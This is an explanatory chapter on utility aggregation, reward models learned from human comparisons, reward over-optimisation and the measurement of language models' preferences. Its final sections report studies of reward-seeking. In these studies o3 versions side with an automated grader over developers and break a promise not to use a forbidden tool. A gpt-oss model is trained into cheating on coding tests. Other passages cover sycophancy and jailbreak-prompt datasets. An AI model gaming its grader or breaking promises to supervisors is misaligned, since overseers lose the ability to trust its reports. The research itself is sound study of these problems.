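Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers represent preferences among lotteries and need not measure welfare. John Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

Suppose two patients' welfare is the number of years they live, and both dislike risk, with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility equal to the square root of that number. One policy gives the first patient 9 years and the second none. Another gives each patient 4 years.

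| | Total welfare | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years and 0 years | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 4 years and 4 years | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

A utilitarian chooses the first policy, but Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is higher for the second. His theorem is still true, but it doesn't imply that the sum is a sum of welfare.

Harsanyi replied that the risks people accept to get something show how much they want it, as long as they aren't gambling for the thrill. If that is right, the square root measures welfare, and the ninth year is worth less to these patients than the first. But his reply is a claim about what welfare is, and the axioms don't imply it. So Sen and Weymark are right about what the theorem proves, for the same reason Ellsberg was right about the woman with the money gambles.

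### Adding utilities requires a common unit

Even someone who accepts Harsanyi's view of welfare has to choose the weights a₁ to aₙ. Suppose Ana has a utility of 0.8 for local sharing and 0.5 for national sharing, while Ben has 0.3 and 0.5. With equal weights, local sharing has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. But the unit of Ben's scale is arbitrary, so we can double his numbers without changing his preferences. National sharing then has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.4. Adding a constant to Ben's numbers would not affect the ranking, because it raises both totals equally. We therefore need a common unit to add utilities, but not a common zero.

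One convention gives each person's best outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. It treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everyone, which is implausible if one person's worst outcome is death and another's is a longer wait. Harsanyi suggested imagining an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. This makes the comparison vivid, but the person imagining it must still judge how bad Ben's disappointment would be compared with Ana's, and two honest people could disagree.

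The lung score avoids the problem by counting days of life, which are the same length for everyone. This is defensible for a public agency because patients can't gain priority by exaggerating how they feel. But it gives each patient's days equal weight, even if one patient would spend them at home and another in intensive care.

The public exercise also needed a common unit. Each participant's weights added up to 100%, so someone with mild opinions had as much influence as someone with intense ones. Because the six groups counted equally, a member of a small group had more influence than a member of a large one. Chatbot developers similarly have to choose how much influence to give each person when the people who rate answers disagree.

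An agreed unit would not settle who should benefit, because maximising the total can make some people worse off. Okada (2026), in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, models regions that combine their waiting lists. Pooling wastes fewer organs, so every region could gain. But when regions differ, a policy that counts all patients equally often takes so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that their own patients would be better off with separate lists. Okada proposes maximising the total while limiting those losses, so that each region does about as well as it would alone. This gives up Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum to keep regions willing to share.

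## Reward models learned from people's comparisons of chatbot answers

The lung committee could list what matters in eight attributes, but nobody has a comparable list for chatbot answers, because users can ask for things as different as a poem, a diagnosis or a code repair. Developers therefore learn much of the objective from people's choices between answers, which they use to fit a reward model. This program takes a prompt (the user's message) and an answer, and returns a number for how good the answer is.

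Researchers first developed the method for control problems, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train neural networks that control robots, and in 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Ouyang's group said it was aligning GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

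### From a choice to a reward

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. It writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers fit a reward model that predicts those choices. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

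The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular alternative from 2023, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the language model directly from the pairs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes DPO as a reformulation of the same objective and notes that the objective stays fixed under either method once the developers have collected their data.

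The usual formula for predicting choices comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a person chooses A is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

This is Chen and Liu's formula for random errors, with rewards in place of expected utilities and σ set to 1. If people choose A 75% of the time, the difference in reward is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

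Training fits the reward model through small corrections. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability *p* of being chosen over answer B. Each time a person picks A, training raises the difference between A's reward and B's by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, and each time a person picks B, training lowers it by an amount proportional to *p*. If people pick A three times out of four, the difference settles at 1.1, where *p* is 0.75. At that point, three choices of A raise the difference by 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 units and one choice of B lowers it by 0.75, so the corrections cancel.

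In practice a developer rarely has four choices between the same two answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward models with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per chatbot on average. A reward model typically learns from one comparison per answer, so it has to estimate an answer's reward from that answer's resemblance to others. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can do this with enough data if the true reward varies smoothly with the answer's features.

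### What does a difference of 1.1 measure?

If one person wavers between two answers and picks A three times out of four, the difference in reward is 1.1. It is also 1.1 if three people always pick A and a fourth always picks B. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from either case. But the person who wavers may barely care which answer she gets, while the person who always picks B may think A is dangerous.

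Mosteller and Nogee also counted choices, but took their utilities from the odds of the bets. A reward model uses the frequency of choices to measure how far apart two answers are in reward. Raters don't choose between gambles or say how much better one answer is, so the unit of reward depends on how noisy their choices are. If raters read more carefully and the share choosing A rose from 75% to 90%, the difference in reward would double from 1.1 to 2.2, even if everyone valued the answers as before.

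Training then averages these rewards, as if they were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Suppose raters compare three answers about a medicine. One is clear and gives the right dose, one is dull and gives the right dose, and one gives the wrong dose. Raters choose the clear answer over the dull one 75% of the time. They choose the dull answer over the wrong one 90% of the time, because one rater in ten misses the error. If the dull answer has a reward of 0, the clear one gets 1.1 and the wrong one −2.2. A language model that gives the clear answer with probability *p* and the wrong one otherwise earns

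1.1p − 2.2(1 − p),

which is zero at *p* = 2/3. These rewards therefore make a one-in-three chance of a wrong dose an acceptable price for clearer writing. No rater accepted that gamble, and few patients would.

### Is the order of the answers enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. When the model is used to choose the best of several answers to a prompt, any increasing function of the true reward leads to the same choice. They therefore propose replacing the Bradley-Terry method with ordinary classifiers, which they tested in more than 12,000 runs.

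That is right for a developer who generates ten answers and sends the user the best. But training changes one model that has to answer every prompt, so improving its answer to one prompt may worsen its answer to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 test examples through a DPO run. The average improved, but 27% of the examples ended up worse than at the start.

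They also prove that no method can make such trade-offs correctly from comparisons alone. For example, two language models might differ on only two prompts, with one giving better medical advice and the other writing a better poem. One developer cares more about the advice and another cares more about the poem, but they agree on which answer to each prompt is better. Their comparisons will therefore be identical, however many they make. Any training method that uses only these comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

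To make the trade-off, a developer needs rewards with a common unit across prompts, though each prompt can have its own zero. The same was true of adding up patients' utilities. Whitfill and Slocum try using money as this unit. They showed five people more than 25,000 pairs of answers and asked how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The value was 6.34 for a pair in which the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a pair of accurate explanations of "nuclear family". The raters said the extra question made each judgment take about 6% to 10% longer.

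| | DPO with comparisons only | DPO with willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model that the rater preferred | 83% | 90% |
| Gave the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Gave the preferred answer when the difference was style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Won against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row comes from a simplified test in which two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. The other rows come from training a real, fairly small language model. The model gave the preferred answer about as often as before, but did better on the pairs people cared about and worse on style. The theory predicts this pattern, though the gains are modest and both versions lost nearly all their contests with GPT-4.

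Willingness to pay also has weaknesses. The raters didn't actually pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum also rescale each rater's answers to have the same spread, so someone who thinks most improvements are trivial counts as much as someone who thinks they are vital. Stated strength of preference equals a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility only under a further assumption, here that utility rises in proportion to money. They suggest studying choices between lotteries in later work, which would measure what the training rule requires but involve asking raters much stranger questions.

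A developer can also collect both comparisons and numerical scores. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that fitting the numerical scores more accurately lowers an upper limit on how often the model will rank two answers in the wrong order.

### Pooling raters amounts to a vote

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that if one person with fixed utilities made many noisy comparisons of the same answers, her choices would reveal those utilities up to a constant. But real data combine the choices of many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or what instructions the rater received.

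They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose, with invented figures, that the information costs each well-off student 1 point in wasted time and is worth 20 points to each poorer one. If 80% of the students are well off, mentioning the grant changes average utility by

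0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2.

But 80% of the students choose the answer that leaves out the grant, so the reward model scores that answer ln 4, or about 1.4, higher, and the language model learns not to mention the grant. The difference would still be 1.4 if the grant decided whether the poorer students could go to college. Adding up points across students assumes a common unit, which Harsanyi's theorem does not supply, but with almost any plausible unit, the majority's small inconvenience matters less than the harm to poorer students of not hearing about the grant.

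Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers.

Suppose five raters compare a short answer, a detailed one and a rambling one. Three raters rank them, from best to worst, as short, detailed, rambling, and the other two rank them as detailed, rambling, short.

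| | Wins against short | Wins against detailed | Wins against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The detailed answer gets the highest reward, although three raters in five prefer the short one. If the developer had not collected the rambling answer, the short one would have come first. Adding an option could also reverse a ranking in Saaty's original method. The raters who prefer the short answer could also make it win by lying. If they claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win with 60%.

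Pooling does no harm when raters' differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the reward model still ranks the answers by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover that ranking in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. They don't conclude that developers should always want average utility. A Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the poorer students but would also limit the influence of a few fanatics.

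Their experiment used a public dataset in which raters had compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on the two combined, then gave the models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
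|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both combined, cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone was no better than chance at identifying the helpful answer. The combined model did almost as well at this as the one trained on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. For the last row, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the model predict a range of possible scores for each answer and used a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that is very good by one standard and very bad by the other then scores poorly. This nearly halved the failures without requiring labels for which standard each rater had used.

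Pooled choices can also be circular even when every rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single score per answer cannot represent this cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer several numbers, which can represent cycles, and reports better results than Bradley-Terry models on several benchmarks. The developer still has to decide what "best" means when, for every answer, most raters prefer a different one.

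### The same problem with a single judge

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) applies the voting analogy to a single judge with no noise, treating prompts as voters and the language model's methods of answering as candidates. In this example, whose figures follow the pattern of one in the paper, the model cannot identify the hard problems in advance and must use the same method for every problem.

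| | Easy problem | Another easy problem | Hard problem | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | **4** |
| Use a specialised trick | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Work slowly and check | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | **2.6** | 3 |

A method gets 2 points for coming first on a problem and 1 for coming second. Working slowly has the highest total utility, but it never comes first, because on easy problems the checking only makes the answer longer. Training on comparisons would therefore favour answering at once. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any starting model and any training procedure that uses only comparisons, there are objectives on which the result falls short of the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available methods.

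This worst case may explain why RLHF worked well for teaching models to follow instructions but poorly for teaching them to backtrack and correct themselves, though it doesn't show how much ordinary chatbots lose. A developer who already knows that checking is valuable can tell raters not to penalise it, but can't do the same for good methods that nobody has thought of yet.

### Training too hard on a learned reward

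A reward model imitates people's judgments imperfectly, and training a chatbot to raise its score exploits the errors. To measure this effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those choices, keeping a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimised answers for the small models' scores and scored the results with the large model. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

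One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Gao and colleagues found that the large model's score then follows

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The distance comes from n through d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. R peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2, which means keeping the best of about 150 answers. Keeping the best of 60,000 would reduce the score by a third. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces d inside the brackets.

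Random error alone would not produce the fall in quality. Suppose the reward equals an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are normally distributed with the same spread. Each extra point of reward then brings half a point of quality on average, so quality still rises. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones tend to be better, and keep rewarding length even when answers have become bloated.

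Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for drifting from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping the training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The experiment used a reward model as its standard of quality, so it measures how far a copy departs from its original but not any mistakes in the original. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the error is present before any over-optimisation begins. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the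 judge. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality.

### Are preferences the right target?

A more basic objection would remain even with better data and statistics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist" to describe the view that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational machines should do so too, and that a machine serves us well by satisfying our preferences, added together if there are many of us. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences in RLHF and DPO to the economic theory of revealed preference.

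Two familiar objections to this view are that people may be unable to compare two options and that they may construct a preference when asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a preference doesn't show why someone holds it. One rater may choose an answer because it is honest, and another may choose the same answer because it is flattering. Their choices look the same in the data, but they would disagree about a flattering lie.

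They also argue that raters' choices in RLHF are evidence about the standards they are asked to apply, rather than about what they want. Developers ask them how well an answer follows the instructions, or which of two answers is less harmful. The distinction affects how a developer should use the results. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, and a developer who only wants to please them should add up their votes. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot ought to do it might give copyright holders a veto.

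Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that everyone affected should negotiate standards that suit an AI system's role, and that the system should meet those standards. They suggest that a good general assistant would not assume it knows what someone wants, would say when two options are hard to compare, and might refuse to help one person hurt another. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against comfort.

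Someone who favours reward models can accept most of this. Asking raters about a standard changes what the reward model learns, but its scores still come from how often raters prefer one answer to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right about what the comparisons are evidence of, but the standards can conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do in the jailbreak experiment, and a developer still needs a way to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

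Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target but distrust negotiation, because the parties might agree on bad values. They want competence to be the objective, subject to requirements of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for cultural and political differences once those requirements are met. Their best evidence is that models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. A developer can test accuracy without a vote, for example by scoring forecasts against what happens. The case is weaker for lawfulness, since laws differ and some require a chatbot to omit things or even endorse particular claims. Kazeev and Phan also concede that how strictly to enforce honesty depends partly on what users will tolerate.

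People could not negotiate over every answer. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that an AI system should approximate the agreement the affected people would reach, and choose case by case between quick approximations and more careful ones.

Another worry is that an assistant that adds up rewards across conversations would steer users towards requests it can satisfy easily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it no preference between one series of tasks and another. But planning ahead could bring the incentive back. Suppose 90% of tasks turn out to be easy, and an assistant with no preference between finishing and stopping stops half of all tasks at random. Finished easy tasks then make up 45% of all tasks, and finished hard ones 5%. If it instead stops every hard task and four-ninths of the easy ones, it still stops half of all tasks, but every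 task it finishes is easy. An assistant that prefers finishing easy tasks to finishing hard ones therefore has a reason to control when tasks end.

### Checks, rubrics and written principles

For some tasks, developers don't need raters. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the greatest advances in reasoning and in using software tools had come from rewards that a computer can check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the usual checks, which compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. These checks don't depend on who the raters are, but they require a task with a known right answer, and they give the full reward to a correct result reached through bad reasoning.

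Rubrics extend the idea to other tasks. The developer writes a list of weighted criteria for a prompt, and another language model usually judges which ones an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that an automatic check is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which using automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that deduct points for spurious steps.

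A rubric brings back the problem of choosing weights. Suppose a rubric for the medicine question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about alcohol and 2 for plain language. An answer that gets the dose wrong but does everything else scores 5, the same as one that gives only the right dose. If the developer splits plain language into three criteria worth 2 points each, the dangerous answer can score 9, while the correct one still scores 5. The developer could instead give no points to any answer without the right dose. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, though, a rubric has weights that a doctor can read and object to.

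Developers also state objectives in prose. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. OpenAI now publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both documents describe how a model should behave and what takes priority when instructions or principles conflict. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that documents governing AI systems should also justify the standards they set for each system's role, on the basis of fair deliberation among the people affected.

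A document written in prose can include reasons, which a table of rewards cannot, and the public can read it. But to use the document in training, a developer has to turn it into examples, comparisons or scores. If its principles include both kindness and frankness, the grader of the answers, which may be another language model, decides how much frankness to give up for a little more kindness. The developer can find out how the grader makes this trade-off by showing it pairs of answers in which one is kinder and the other is franker, much as Keeney asked Nair to trade retained earnings against the retirement plan.

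## Measuring the preferences of language models

Developers use a reward model, a rubric or a constitution to specify what they want from a chatbot, but the trained chatbot may act on something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an earlier program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. As long as running right led to the coin, developers could not tell the difference from the program's score. Developers therefore have to measure separately which preferences a finished system acts on. Researchers have tried to do this with methods that psychologists and economists first used on people, including opinion surveys, personality tests and choices between pairs of outcomes.

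### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes. Some are personal, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook. Others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the outcomes.

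Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. After each round of questions, they estimated the utilities, then asked about pairs that had seldom come up and whose two outcomes had nearly equal estimates.

Their formula for turning choices into utilities goes back to Thurstone, whose method Mosteller and Nogee had borrowed for their poker dice. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, which says how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The chance that the model picks x over y is

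Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should pick the first about 76% of the time.

### Tests of consistency

A model that answered at random would give circular preferences for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found a rate below 1% for the largest models. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge were more decisive, and their fitted utilities predicted more of the choices not used to fit them.

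The expected utility test is more demanding because it requires utilities that can be averaged. The researchers added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices. If $100 has a utility of 0.8 and nothing has −0.4, the lottery should have a utility of 0.2. The gap between the estimated utility and this average shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for events without stated odds. For example, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 with the average utility across possible candidates.

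They also asked open-ended questions, such as which museum painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### Exchange rates between lives

To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues asked about various numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Two quantities with the same utility give an exchange rate. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, since ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly this rate. They also implied that lives in Pakistan were worth more than lives in China, and that both were worth more than lives in the United States. GPT-4o's own wellbeing received more weight than a middle-class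 American's. When asked directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, the same model may answer no.

These rates depend only on which quantities the model finds equally good, so they don't require a cardinal scale. But if the curve is read as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, saving ten lives for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between saving one and saving a hundred, because ln 10 is halfway between ln 1 and ln 100. Anyone who only wanted to save as many people as possible would take the toss, which saves 50.5 on average.

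### Retraining on a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace one model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, they had Llama 3.3 70B play six Americans whose ages, jobs and incomes came from census data. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose each answer as often as the assembly did. On questions it had not seen, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell.

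This shows that ordinary training can change a model's answers to such questions. But the new questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions, and the target was one language model's impression of what Americans want, with no votes from real citizens.

### When a model has to pick A or B

Even the leading models of early 2025 sometimes picked the same letter when the order of the two options was swapped. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a repeated "A" indicates indifference. Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as an even split, and the utilities fitted this way predicted other choices better.

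However, a chooser who could not compare the car with the money, like the engineer with two job offers, might answer the same way. Offering $3,100 would help to tell the two apart, but the jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, allowed indifference as an answer and report that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate. A forced choice can make a slight preference look strong. A model that only slightly favours one country may still choose it every time, and a formula based on how often each option is chosen will then produce a large difference in utility. A slight preference can still matter, because a hospital that used such a model to break thousands of ties would disadvantage the same people each time.

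Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the words of an answer instead of its number, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues had found much steadier results for the utilities they measured. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and inserted pages of computer code, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. Both results can be right, since Khan and colleagues used rating scales, while Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of options and averaged the choices over both orders.

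### The same choice in a news article or a school essay

Those changes all left the model's task the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared the results with the choices the models made when asked a plain question.

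The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the changes were often large for human lives and animals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none of them when it was asked the plain question.

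Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. They calculated each rate by setting the utility of "no change" to 0 and dividing one outcome's utility by another's, whereas Mazeika and colleagues compared quantities. The two measures can differ greatly. On the American curve above, doubling an outcome's utility from 2.3 to 4.6 raises the number of lives it is worth from 10 to about 100.

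The shifts could mean that a model's values depend on its task, or that the model is predicting what each kind of reader wants to hear. Trhlik and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct. Either way, a safety test based on plain questions would be poor evidence about an assistant that writes essays.

### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as random variation around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested that assumption on seven models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

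If every item's score varies by the same kind of random error, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule too often for it to be chance, even when the wording and order stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

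Breaking the 80% rule does not by itself refute the formula in *Utility Engineering*, which allows the utilities of some outcomes to vary more than those of others. The cycle is harder to reconcile with the formula. A model that fits the formula picks the outcome with the higher average utility more than half the time, so its usual choices cannot form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues get a better fit in many cases by assuming that a model switches between several consistent rankings, much as a pool of raters would. The effective number of rankings ranged from one to almost five. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one on three of the tasks but about three for jokes. Additional rankings don't necessarily reflect different values. OLMo 3 7B had nearly five for city populations, more likely because it lacked accurate information about them.

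Models' numerical estimates of people's preferences are also inconsistent. Someone who would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another should want $20 to swap the first for the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, applied checks of this kind to models' estimates of what a person would pay, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise those estimates.

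### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.6 Plus, using choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, so the original finding holds up well when preferences are measured in the same format.

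They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice with different prompts. Other language models judged the results without being shown which prompt had produced each one.

| Prompts compared | Wins for the first |
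|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea for extra effort | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no sponsor at all | 40.5% |

A plea for effort improved the models' work, so they could evidently do better, but the promise of a preferred outcome made no reliable difference. In the last row, however, the models did worse when winning would fund something harmful. Training against harmful requests might explain that even if the models weren't weighing outcomes.

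The preferences may still be meaningful. A professional translator who prefers cats to dogs would probably not do worse work for a dogs' charity, and a model trained to serve every user equally well might likewise keep its preferences out of its work. Zhou and Ackerman cite experiments by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

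### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured a preference that training might create. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. A model that does what its developers intend will behave the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell these models apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

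Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders wanted double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code for tasks that mentioned neither preference. The researchers measured how much the model sided with the grader by how closely the copies' quotation marks followed the grader's preference. The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it.

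The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single capability-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more on average, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. The models' preferences among those three changed little.

A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. OpenAI's leaders always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

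| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version of the model and by about 68 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so telling it that the grader wanted results changed little. Telling it that the grader wanted honesty made it mostly honest.

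The method also gave mostly correct answers for models whose loyalties the researchers had chosen, though it worked less well for one they had trained to please users. It found a much stronger pull towards the grader in a version of gpt-oss-120b whose training by Redwood Research had led it to cheat on coding tests. The average shift on one feature of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

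### What training on a reward does to preferences

The o3 results show that a score can rise during training while a change in what it depends on goes unnoticed. If the model keeps promises because it expects the grader to check them, it may stop when it expects no check. Improving the grader would correct the behaviour that is graded, but that behaviour would still depend on whether the model expects to be checked.

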